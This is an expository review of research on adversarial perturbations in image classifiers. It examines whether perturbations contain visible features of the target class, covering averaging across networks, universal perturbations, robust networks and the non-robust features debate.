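The simplest way to find out whether a perturbation contains anything of its target class is to look at it. The changes are too small to see, so researchers multiply them, often by ten, and add the result to a uniform mid-grey image. Brighter and darker areas then show where the attack raised or lowered the pixel values. For a standard classifier and a single photograph, the picture usually looks like coloured static. If the perturbation made the classifier label a dog as a sports car, for example, the picture would probably show no wheels.

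Several procedures bring out recognisable shapes, but each changes something about the original attack. The shapes may therefore come from that change rather than from the kind of perturbation that originally fooled the network.

### Why a single perturbation looks like noise

*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) suggests two reasons why the target class can be hard to recognise in a perturbation. First, attacks follow the network's gradient, which is noisy. Second, a network doesn't need every part of an object to classify it, so an attack only has to alter the parts that particular network uses. For example, a perturbation might show only part of a car's wheel arch, obscured by noise.

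The static follows a pattern. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compares where the gradient is large with where the photograph has edges. For standard networks the correlation is −0.45, so the gradient is strongest in flat areas and weak along outlines, which people mostly rely on to recognise drawings. For robust networks the correlation is +0.56, even though both kinds of network respond to the same object.

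A noisy gradient is also weak evidence about what a network uses. Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that the gradients of a standard classifier can change arbitrarily with no effect on its loss or accuracy, as *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) recounts. For example, adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves the differences between logits, and so the output, unchanged. But the gradient of the sports-car logit can now look like anything, which is a good reason to distrust pictures of a single logit's gradient. The added function can't explain the static in a targeted attack that uses the cross-entropy loss, because that attack follows the difference between two logits' gradients, where the function cancels.

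### Averaging over 270 networks

If the static differs from one network to the next, averaging should remove it. Menn and colleagues downloaded 274 ImageNet classifiers and set four aside for testing. They made ten copies of each photograph with slightly different random noise, attacked every copy on each of the other 270 networks, and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations. Averaging over 270 networks shrinks independent static by a factor of about 16, the square root of 270, while a pattern common to all of them keeps its full strength.

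Untargeted attacks produced clear shapes of the source class. The perturbation for a photograph of a tree frog contained a frog, and the one for a great white shark contained the outline of a shark. Each shape is a negative of the photographed object, and the researchers invert it for display. Adding the negative to the photograph of the frog lowers the contrast of the features that identify the frog, an effect that Menn and colleagues call masking. One test network, DenseNet-121, classified the original as a tree frog with 87.5% confidence and the masked version as an African chameleon with 81.0%.

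To test whether other people could see the shapes, the researchers produced perturbations for 200 photographs from 20 classes and divided them into four sets. Twelve participants per set assigned each perturbation to one of the 20 classes. Excluding the best and worst scores in each set, participants averaged 80.7% correct, compared with 5% for guessing. VGG-16, which wasn't among the 270 networks, classified 56% of the same averaged perturbations correctly, but only 5.5% of perturbations from a single network, about the same as chance.

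Menn and colleagues also ruled out some ways in which the procedure could have created the shapes:

- Averages over the 270 networks without the added random noise still contained the shapes, though less distinctly.
- The researchers let pixel values run outside the legal range. A white pixel in a legal image can only get darker, so after inversion it would show up as bright, and the perturbation would look like the photograph for no interesting reason.
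- Two attacks that search by trial and error, without any gradient, produced the same kind of shapes. One of them changes only three pixels at a time and took about 80 hours of computing per photograph, so the researchers ran it on just ten.

On CIFAR-10, the average for a dog showed mainly its face.

They then asked whether the shapes cause the errors. They split each perturbation into an object part and a background part using ImageNet-S, a version of the dataset in which the object in each photograph is marked pixel by pixel. Perturbing only the object lowered the average accuracy of the four test networks from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack. Perturbing only the background lowered it only to between 61% and 69%, although the background made up about 55% of the picture. Menn and colleagues conclude that human-identifiable features are critical to the attack. However,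 they count everything inside the object's outline as such a feature, including any static that remains there, so the result shows only that the attack works mostly on the object.

A second problem is that averaging may keep only what networks share. The researchers argue that it leaves the essence of the perturbations unaltered, because the average still fools networks, but their figures suggest that something is lost. When they set every change to 0.02 up or down (about 5 levels), a perturbation made for ResNet-50 alone reduced that network's accuracy to 0% but left the other three test networks at 63.3%. The averaged perturbation reduced those three to 13.2%, and reduced ResNet-50, which wasn't among the 270 either, to 13%. So the average is far better against networks in general and slightly worse against the one network that the single perturbation was made for. Averaging removes the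 part that was specific to ResNet-50, and we can't learn what that part was by looking at the average.

Menn and colleagues present much less evidence for targeted attacks, with only two examples, both between closely related classes. A Siamese cat pushed towards "tiger" gets orange fur, stronger stripes and orange eyes instead of blue ones. A hen pushed towards "cock" gets a larger, redder crest. The researchers amplified these changes for display until the largest was half the full brightness range, and they did not run a recognition test with people.

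With unrelated classes, such as a car and a snake, features from different networks' perturbations tend to cancel when averaged. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022), an earlier version of the work, explains why. A photograph has only one frog to mask, and it is in the same place for every network, but there are many ways to turn a car into a plane. Similarly, in turning a dog into a sports car, one network's perturbation may put a wheel where another's puts a windscreen. The average is then unrecognisable, even if each perturbation contains parts of a car. The famous frog is therefore little evidence either way about whether perturbations look like the target class.

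### One pattern for many photographs

The cancelling doesn't arise if the attacker stays with one network and averages over photographs instead. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, did this with targeted universal perturbations. They looked for a single pattern $v$, with no change above 10 levels, that would make a network classify most photographs as a chosen class $t$. For each photograph $x$ they minimised

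$$\max\left(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x+v) - z_t(x+v),\; -\kappa\right)$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The loss stops falling once the target leads every other class by a margin $\kappa$, which they set to 10. They also blocked the gradient through the other logits, so that the optimisation only ever raises the target logit. An ordinary targeted attack works partly by removing the source class, and this version leaves that part out, which makes it a better place to look for the target.

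When the target was "sea lion", the researchers looked more closely at the perturbation and noticed patterns resembling sea lions. They repeated the attack on five networks with seven other targets, including a fig, a barometer and a combination lock, and found relevant patterns in most of the perturbations. They made these judgements themselves, and they knew the target each time, which makes a resemblance easier to see.

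Logits provide evidence that doesn't depend on how a perturbation looks to a person. An ImageNet classifier produces 1,000 logits for any input, including a perturbation on its own. Zhang and colleagues compared the logits for the sum of two inputs with the logits for each input alone, using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two lists rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. They first tested this on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 pairs the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those the correlation identified which one.

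Their *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images* applies the method to a photograph of a lorikeet, a small parrot, on the network VGG19:

| Added to the lorikeet | Label of the sum | Correlation with the photograph | Correlation with what was added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a macaque | lorikeet, 98% | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Random noise | lorikeet, 100% | 0.97 | 0.21 |
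| Universal perturbation, no target | Yorkshire terrier, 6% | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Universal perturbation, target "sea lion" | sea lion, 100% | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| Single-image perturbation, no target | macaw, 50% | 0.95 | −0.01 |
| Single-image perturbation, target "sea lion" | sea lion, 8% | 0.62 | 0.25 |

When the targeted universal perturbation is added to the lorikeet image, the network's scores are nearly the same as for the perturbation alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations are features and that images behave like noise to them, which reverses the usual description.

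The last row is the relevant one for a single dog turned into a sports car. There, by contrast, the perturbation correlates only weakly with the final scores. Zhang and colleagues infer that a single-image perturbation has no independent features of the target and forms them only in combination with the photograph. If that is right, magnifying the perturbation by itself won't reveal the target's features. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the single-image attack only just succeeded, with 8% confidence in "sea lion", while the universal one reached 100%. A stronger single-image attack might have had a higher correlation.

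The claim that images act like noise holds in one respect, which is that it barely matters which photographs the attacker uses to build the pattern. On VGG16, perturbations built with ImageNet photographs moved 75.0% of test images to the target on average, and perturbations built with three other collections, one of which had only pictures of places, moved between 73.4% and 75.1%. But when the researchers built the pattern on a background of random noise instead of photographs, it moved practically no photographs to "sea lion", and VGG19 classified the pattern itself as a zebra, perhaps because it had stripes.

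The pattern made with a plain white background looked much like the successful ones, and VGG19 classified it as a sea lion on its own. But when added to photographs, it reached the target class only 0.1% of the time. So a perturbation can look like its target class to people, and be classified as that class by the network, but still be useless as an attack.

Transfer between networks raises a similar doubt. If the visible sea lion caused the misclassification, other networks should respond to it too. A perturbation made for VGG19 changed the labels of 44.5% of images to "sea lion" on VGG16, which has almost the same architecture, but only 0.01% to 0.02% on three networks of other designs. It changed the labels of 35% to 54% of images on those three, but almost always to something other than sea lion. Either the shape is too faint for the other networks, or most of the effect comes from patterns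 specific to VGG networks that happen to accompany the shape.

### Lifting the size limit

In *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021) sought a single perturbation that would make a network label every photograph in one class as another, such as every ostrich as a zebra, while photographs of other things kept their labels. At each step, the algorithm takes a batch that is half ostriches and half other photographs, and combines the gradient that moves the ostriches towards "zebra" with the gradient that moves everything else towards its correct class. Each pixel value could change by at most 15 levels. The researchers tested ten pairs of classes on each of four networks, and the average share of unseen source-class photographs that moved to the target class ranged from 71% to 86% across the networks. The control over other classes was loose, since 24%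 to 37% of their photographs also ended up in the target class.

Next they removed the size limit and let the algorithm run until it fooled the network on every test photograph. Salient features of the target class then appeared repeatedly across the perturbation. Separate runs gave different perturbations with the same characteristic features. The features were clearer when the source and target looked less alike. This seems to contradict Menn and colleagues, who got nothing conclusive from unrelated classes, but the two procedures average over different things. The sports car features in a single network's perturbations are probably much the same for every dog, whereas they vary across 270 networks.

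These perturbations had no size limit, so they could be visible, unlike the ones that needed explaining, but their sizes are less extreme than "unlimited" suggests. Akhtar and colleagues measured the perturbations for the network MobileNet-V2 once they fooled it on 95% of the training photographs. Their average lengths ranged from about 3,590, for turning airships into space shuttles, to 7,450, for turning school buses into space shuttles. On a 224 by 224 image, these are typical changes of 9 to 19 levels per value. The perturbations of Szegedy and colleagues averaged less than 2 levels, so these are several times larger, and a careful viewer would often notice them. Still, the shortest are within the limit of 4,500 that Akhtar and colleagues used for attacks they describe as imperceptible or nearly so.

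A further variant of their method returns to a small limit of 10 levels and produces much clearer pictures. The attack pushes one starting photograph and 255 others, none of them from the target class, towards the target. Every so often, the program runs the perturbation alone through the network without its final classifying layers and finds the regions that most strongly activate the deeper layers. It multiplies those regions by five, sets the rest to zero and continues the attack from the result. For "nail", recognisable nails appear on VGG-16. Since the attack uses no pictures of nails, the shapes must come from the network.

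Akhtar and colleagues say that this weakens the argument that networks and people see differently. It does show that a standard network has learned something about the shape of a nail, and that an attack can reveal it. But the filter removes most of the perturbation, and the removed part may be what makes small attacks work.

### Networks that resist small perturbations

The most convincing pictures come from robust networks. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared the gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks after only scaling them and removing extreme values. The robust networks' gradients followed edges and other features that people would notice, while the standard networks' gradients looked like noise. The researchers then ran untargeted PGD against both kinds of network. The attack often produced an image that a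 person could take for a member of the new class when the network was robust, but only a noisy version of the original when it was standard.

Their budgets allowed changes far too large to be invisible. For a subset of ImageNet they allowed an $L_2$ length of 40, compared with 1 in training, which corresponds to a typical change of about 26 levels per value. They acknowledge that a change this large can alter the true class of an image. The comparison is still useful because the standard network got the same budget and its attacked images still looked like noise. The large budget alone therefore doesn't explain the shapes that appeared with the robust network.

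Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used targeted attacks to generate images. They ran PGD towards a chosen class on a robust network and got pictures that resembled the class, including when they started from rough hand-drawn sketches of animals. The ImageNet network that produced these pictures classified only 45% of photographs correctly. It had evidently learned what many classes look like without being good at telling all 1,000 apart.

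Some of the resemblance to the target class was there from the start, because the attack generated each picture from a random blur with the average colours and layout of that class. A beach scene, for example, began as something like a beach. One of the scores on which the pictures did well also depends on a classifier. The Inception Score rewards images that another network classifies confidently, and the pictures scored 259, against 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. They did much worse on a measure that compares the statistics of generated and real images, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which can transfer to the network used to compute the Inception Score.

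Robust training doesn't guarantee a resemblance either. One of their robust classifiers, trained only to separate horses from zebras, failed to produce a meaningful translation from one animal to the other. They suggest that when a task is too easy, a network may rely on something like the background and never learn stripes. The images that Salvatore and colleagues generated from pure noise were recognisable only when they used the most robust networks, so the starting image probably matters too.

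The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that the evidence for the wider claim that robust networks see more as people do has also been mostly pictures. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested this claim with benchmarks of how closely a network's internal representations match human ones, and found that a closer match and greater robustness don't always occur together. Some of the benchmarks that best predicted robustness measured whether a network prefers texture to shape.

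### Why robust gradients look better

According to Menn and colleagues, adversarial training makes gradients clearer because it in effect penalises long gradients. The penalty discourages noise, which adds length without improving the classification. It also spreads the gradient out. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value and their weights must sum to 1. Weights of 1.5 and −0.5 work as well as 0.5 and 0.5, but their squares sum to 2.5 instead of 0.5, which makes the gradient longer. Penalising length therefore favours the even weights, so the gradient shows an object's whole surface rather than scattered pixels.

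*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) relies on a geometric explanation by Srinivas and colleagues. Real photographs occupy a thin curved surface within the space of all possible images. If a network is less sensitive to changes that leave this surface than to changes along it, its gradient must point roughly along the surface, in directions in which real photographs differ. Following the gradient from a photograph of a dog then leads towards other things that could appear in a photograph.

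Both explanations describe what training does to a network, so results from a robust network don't automatically apply to the standard one. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* and *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* use robust networks because their gradients differ from those of standard networks. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) describes robust training as imposing a "human prior" on what a network may learn. If the experimenter imposes the human-looking features, finding them afterwards is little evidence of what the network would have learned without that prior.

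Tsipras and colleagues have a simple mathematical model of the difference. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong feature, which equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $+\eta$ or $-\eta$, depending on the class. With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, any one of them predicts the class barely better than a coin toss. But the standard deviation of their average is only 0.01, a third of its mean distance from zero, so the sign of the average gives the right class 99.9% of the time. A standard classifier will use the weak features because together they are more accurate than the strong one.

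An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 moves the average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. To flip the strong feature, the attacker would have to change it by more than 1. A robust classifier therefore ignores the weak features and has 95% accuracy, with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable in this model. A classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary examples can have at most 19% under attack.

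In the model, fooling the robust classifier takes one large, visible change. The attack on the standard classifier shifts each of 10,000 features slightly, so that its average matches its average in the other class. The shift therefore contains accurate information about that class. In real photographs, some values would go up and others down, so a magnified picture of the perturbation could look like static even though all of it came from the target class.

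## Can another network learn the target class from the perturbations alone?

In the simple model from Tsipras and colleagues, a perturbation can look like static and still contain accurate information about the target class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether perturbations of real photographs also contain such information. They trained a new network on pictures whose labels matched only the perturbations, then tested it on ordinary photographs. If perturbations towards "car" had nothing in common with real cars, the new network shouldn't recognise a car.

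### Useful features that an attack can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. They rescale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right]\ge\rho$$

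This means that the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still predicts the class under attack:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of perturbations within the budget, and "inf" is the lowest value any of them can produce. A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition, with ρ clearly above zero, but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. It predicts the class on ordinary images, but an attacker can make it predict the wrong one.

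The model from Tsipras and colleagues contains both kinds. Its strong feature matches the class 95% of the time, so the average of $y\cdot f(x)$ is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can lower this only to 0.84. The mean of the 10,000 weak features, rescaled to variance 1, is slightly more useful, with an average $y\cdot f(x)$ of about 0.95, but the same attacker can lower that to −0.95.

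The loss in ordinary training doesn't favour ears or a tail over an equally predictive pattern that people can't see, so a network will use both. On this account, networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because they are sensitive to patterns that do predict the class.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the definitions to more than two classes. A feature for "dog" is robust if it still indicates "dog" after the perturbation, and non-robust if it indicates another class.

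### A dog photograph with the label "automobile"

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, which has no sports cars but does have a class called "automobile". For a photograph of a dog, it goes as follows:

- The researchers train an ordinary network on the correctly labelled photographs.
- They draw a target class at random, say "automobile", and run 100 steps of PGD against this network to move the dog photograph towards it. The $L_2$ budget is 0.5, a typical change of about 2.3 brightness levels per value.
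- They store the perturbed photograph under "automobile" and discard the label "dog". To a person, it is a picture of a dog with the wrong label.
- After doing this for the whole training set, they train a new network from scratch on the result, with no special defence.
- They test the new network on ordinary, unperturbed photographs with their true labels.

When targets are chosen at random, the visible content of a picture is unrelated to its label. The pictures labeled "automobile" show all ten classes about equally often, including some real automobiles, because the random draw sometimes picks the true class. A network that learned nothing from the perturbations should be right about 10% of the time.

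In another version, the target is always the class after the true one in the dataset's list, so every picture of a dog is labelled "frog", and every picture labelled "automobile" shows an aeroplane.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs with true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

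Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". All nine are animal classes, so only the CIFAR-10 result includes perturbations between animals and vehicles.

### Why fixed targets are the stricter test

With fixed targets, the visible content predicts the label. A network that learned only from that content would call every real dog a frog and every real aeroplane an automobile, and would score close to 0% on the true labels. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must have relied on something in the perturbations, even though every picture also contained an easier visible clue.

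Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the network had learned more from the perturbations or from the visible content. It gave 43.7% of ordinary test photographs their true label and 16.2% the shifted label that the visible content would have taught it. When they built the fixed-target set with a robust network instead, the new network gave 5.8% their true label and 65.5% the shifted one. Perturbations within this size limit rarely change a robust network's prediction, so they carried little information about the target, and the new network learned from the visible content.

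As a check, the researchers also tested both networks on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of test photographs. Accuracy was 55% for the network trained with random targets and 44% for the one trained with fixed targets.

Other researchers have repeated the experiment with mixed results. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, used a smaller network, larger budgets and only 10 steps of PGD. With fixed targets and an $L_2$ budget of 2.5, the new network gave 33.2% of photographs their true label and 27.3% the shifted one. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, it gave 23.7% their true label and 40.4% the shifted one.

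*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) reports higher accuracy on CIFAR-10. With $L_2$ perturbations, the new networks reached 77.1% for random targets and 42.8% for fixed ones, and with $L_\infty$ perturbations they reached 77.2% and 51.5%. On MNIST, however, fixed targets with $L_\infty$ perturbations gave only 10.3%, about the same as guessing. Networks can learn real classes from perturbations, but whether they rely more on the perturbation than on the visible picture depends on the attack and the data.

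### The link to transfer

If different networks learn similar non-robust features, a perturbation that changes those features in one network should also fool another. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five architectures on the fixed-target set, which they had made with ResNet-50. The architectures that learned the true classes best from this set were also the ones that, when trained normally, were most often fooled by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The same pattern appeared when an attack counted as successful only if the network predicted the attacker's chosen class.

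This agrees with the hypothesis, but a correlation across five architectures can't rule out that some other similarity to ResNet-50 makes an architecture both easier to fool and better at learning from that network's perturbations.

### Filtering the training pictures

If vulnerability comes from non-robust features in the data, removing them should produce a robust network without adversarial training. No one can delete such features from a photograph directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network as a filter. For each training photograph $x$, they started from an unrelated photograph and changed it by gradient descent until the robust network represented it in nearly the same way as $x$:

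$$\min_{x_r}\ \|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

Here $g$ gives the values in the last layer before the logits. The new picture $x_r$ gets the label of $x$. It should contain the features that the robust network uses, while anything left over from the starting picture has no relation to the label. The researchers also made a control set by the same procedure, with a standard network in place of the robust one.

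| Pictures and training | No attack | $L_2$ budget 0.25 | $L_2$ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original pictures, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Pictures filtered by a robust network, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Pictures filtered by a standard network, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

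Changing only the training pictures raised accuracy under attack from 4.49% to 48.20% at the smaller budget. The training data therefore affect robustness, although the filtered pictures provide only part of the robustness that adversarial training does. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. Their network kept 18.93% accuracy at the larger budget, slightly below the original figure. They judge this too weak to show that robust features alone make a network robust.

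Ilyas and colleagues give a mathematical example of how non-robust features can arise from the data. The two classes are Gaussian clouds centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with the same covariance $\Sigma$. The best classifier is the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which gives more weight to a direction the less the data vary along it.

Suppose the class averages are +1 and −1 along direction A, with a standard deviation of 1, and +0.1 and −0.1 along direction B, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The weights are 1 for A and 40 for B, so a typical member of the positive class scores 1 + 4 = 5. Lowering B by 0.2 lowers the score by 8, to −3, and the classifier mislabels the example. Lowering A by 0.2 lowers the score by only 0.2. An accurate classifier should use B because it separates the classes better than A, even though a small change can reverse its sign.

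The classifier is vulnerable because it measures distance relative to how much the data vary in each direction, while the attacker's budget treats all directions alike. The researchers prove that robust training keeps the same class averages but acts as if the data varied more in every direction, which reduces the weight on directions like B the most. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves a similar result for a small convolutional network on artificial data with sparse robust features and dense non-robust ones. In that setting, adversarial training strengthens the network's learning of robust features and suppresses its learning of non-robust ones.

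### Do visible features leak into the perturbations?

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied to each in *Discussion and Author Responses*. One concern was that the new network might learn from faint traces of ordinary visible features.

In their reply, they explain how this could happen. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by at most 0.1, so it is robust. When the pictures are given random labels, the feature is uncorrelated with the labels. But the attack raises it by 0.1 in every picture labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in every picture labelled "dog". The new training set contains a weak but consistent clue, from which a network could learn the visible difference between cats and dogs.

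Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10 using ten features from a robust linear classifier, one for each class. Because the features are linear, Goh could prove that they are robust within an $L_2$ budget of 0.25. A linear model trained on only these features of the random-target pictures classified 23.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly. The matching figure for the network on CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, although Goh uses 88%, which is the restricted ImageNet result. Leakage could therefore account for about a quarter of the network's accuracy above the 10% expected from guessing. This is a lower bound, since a non-linear model might find more.

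With fixed targets, the same linear model scored 6.81%, below chance. In the cat and dog example, perturbing a dog image towards "cat" raises the visible feature only from −1 to −0.9. The feature still indicates a dog, but the image is labeled "cat", so a model trained on it learns the wrong association. Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the fixed-target result. The fixed-target figure of 43.7% is therefore better evidence than the higher figure of 63.3%.

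Menn and colleagues also explain the relabelling result by arguing that the perturbations contain faint, human-recognisable shapes that match the new labels, and that the new network learns from these shapes. But their averaged perturbations showed no recognisable shapes for unrelated classes.

### What counts as a non-robust feature?

The definition of a non-robust feature also allows some odd cases. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), they appear even among linear features, for which robust usefulness has a simple form:

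$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The first term is the feature's usefulness. The second is the most an attacker can shift the feature, where $a$ is the feature's list of weights, $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is the feature's standard deviation over the data, and $\|a\|_*$ is the most the feature can change per unit of budget. Goh plotted both quantities for the basic patterns along which CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs vary. Fine-grained patterns were less useful and less robust, and no single pattern was useful but non-robust.

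Combining patterns can produce a useful but non-robust feature in two ways. Many weak, fragile patterns can add up to a useful one, as in the model from Tsipras and colleagues. A useful robust feature can also be mixed with a useless fragile one. Suppose the robust feature has a usefulness of 0.9, and an attacker can shift the useless one by 5. Their sum, rescaled to a variance of 1, has a usefulness of about 0.64, and an attack on the useless part alone lowers this to about −2.9. The mixture therefore counts as useful and non-robust, even though its usefulness comes entirely from the robust feature.

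If networks relied on mixtures like this, a perturbation could make a network classify a dog as a car without containing anything of a car. The attack would change only the useless part of the mixture, and the useful part would still match the original picture. A network trained on the perturbed pictures would then learn the shifted labels. But in the original fixed-target experiment, the trained network gave true labels far more often than shifted ones. Goh agrees with Engstrom and colleagues that this result is strong evidence against networks relying on such mixtures.

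Nakkiran objects more generally that the definition is vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features under it. For any robust feature, one can define another function that has the same value on every image in the data distribution and the opposite value on slightly altered images that never occur there. The two are equally useful, but an attacker can reverse the second. The definition counts any function as a feature, whether or not a network could learn it, so we learn nothing about a dataset from the fact that it has non-robust features.

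Engstrom and colleagues don't answer this point directly. In replying to Goh, they accept that the framework doesn't capture features precisely, and say that its purpose was to describe and predict their experimental results. That is a reasonable defence of the experiments, which don't depend on the definition. A new network couldn't have learned to recognise ordinary photographs from a function that exists only in theory. But the objection weakens any claim that rests on the definition alone, such as the claim that a dataset "contains" non-robust features.

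### Learning from the first network's mistakes

The new network is never trained on correct labels, but the first network was, and it helped to produce every training example. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, therefore argues that the experiment is a form of distillation, a standard technique in which one network learns by imitating another.

To show that the perturbations aren't necessary, Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, after which it classified about 63% of test photographs correctly. Wallace then used it to label the 50,000 training photographs and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unperturbed, mislabelled photographs classified 49.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly.

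In a second demonstration, Wallace trained a network on handwritten digits and had it label Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, so a dress might get the label "8". A new network trained only on the clothes and these labels classified 91.04% of handwritten digits correctly.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that they had distillation in mind. The second network must be learning the same features as the first, not copying its weights, because the experiment also works between different architectures. If the first network relied on features that don't generalise, the second would learn those and fail on ordinary photographs. They suggest that Wallace's mislabelled photographs work in a similar way. A half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A new network could then learn that association, which also helps it recognise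 real frogs.

The reply addresses whether the features are useful, but Wallace's results still limit what the experiment shows about a single perturbation. A picture of a dress does not contain an 8, but a network could learn the digits because thousands of labelled pictures together revealed how the first network makes its decisions. Similarly, 50,000 perturbed photographs could teach a network about cars even if no single perturbation contained much of a car.

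The experiment also doesn't prove that the target's features cause the original misclassification. PGD follows the gradient, so it may pick up features of the target along the way. In Nakkiran's example, a dog image perturbed towards "plane" becomes slightly bluer because planes usually appear against the sky. Engstrom and colleagues answer that if only a little of this information leaked in, the new network would have relied on the visible picture instead, as it did in Nakkiran's $L_\infty$ test but not in their own. Nakkiran also constructed successful attacks from which a new network learns almost nothing about the target. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such attacks "adversarial bugs".

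### Perturbations as sums of training images

Kumano and colleagues offer a theory of how a single perturbation could contain information about a whole class. They analyse a network with one hidden layer and two classes, say cars ($y=+1$) and dogs ($y=-1$). They assume that the training images are nearly perpendicular to one another, as long lists of numbers often are, and that training continues indefinitely. Under these conditions, earlier work had proved that the network's decision on an image $z$ is the sign of

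$$F(z)=\sum_n \lambda_n y_n\langle x_n,z\rangle$$

where the $x_n$ are the $N$ training images, the weights $\lambda_n$ are all positive, and the angle brackets measure how well two images align. In effect, the network compares $z$ with every car and every dog in its training set. The strongest perturbation towards "car" within an $L_2$ budget ε is then

$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\frac{\sum_n\lambda_n y_n x_n}{\left\|\sum_n\lambda_n y_n x_n\right\|}$$

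This perturbation is the weighted sum of all the car images minus the weighted sum of all the dog images, scaled down to the budget. It literally contains images of the target class, but thousands of pictures are superimposed, so a person might see only noise.

The theory also explains why a new network can learn from mislabelled pictures. The perturbation is $+\eta$ for pictures labelled "car" and $-\eta$ for pictures labelled "dog". Multiplying each perturbation by its label gives $+\eta$, so every training example pushes the new network in the same direction. The visible pictures have random labels, so their contributions mostly cancel. For test images that slightly resemble many training images, the influence of the perturbations exceeds that of the visible pictures by a factor that grows with the square root of $N$. This does not hold for test images that closely resemble a few particular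 training images.

This proof requires a budget smaller than those used in practice by a factor of about $\sqrt{N}$, which is over 200 for the CIFAR-10 training set. It also covers random labels without covering flipped labels, which resemble the stricter fixed-target test. For flipped labels, Kumano and colleagues have to assume that standard networks focus on non-robust features, which is much of what the experiment was meant to establish.

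A follow-up, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), removes the restrictions on the training images and the budget. A perturbation is again approximately a weighted sum of the training images, but the weights now also depend on how similarly the network's hidden units respond to the attacked image and to each training image. The new network agrees with the original on images far enough from the boundary, provided that two simplified versions of the networks also agree there. But the theorem requires very wide networks whose weights hardly change during training, whereas the weights of networks that classify photographs well usually change much more. The required width grows at least as fast as the square of the number of pixel values, and that square is about 9.4 million for CIFAR-10, although about 100 units were enough in the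 researchers' experiments on artificial data.

One test in the earlier paper shows that perturbations can pass on whatever a network has learned, including labels it has only memorised. Kumano and colleagues trained a network on images of noise with random labels, so it could learn only which label belonged to which image. They then made perturbations from this network and added them to fresh noise. A new network trained on the results matched up to 99% of the original noise images to their random labels, compared with about 50% without the perturbations. The evidence that perturbations contain information about real cars therefore comes from testing a network trained on them with photographs that neither it nor the first network saw in training.

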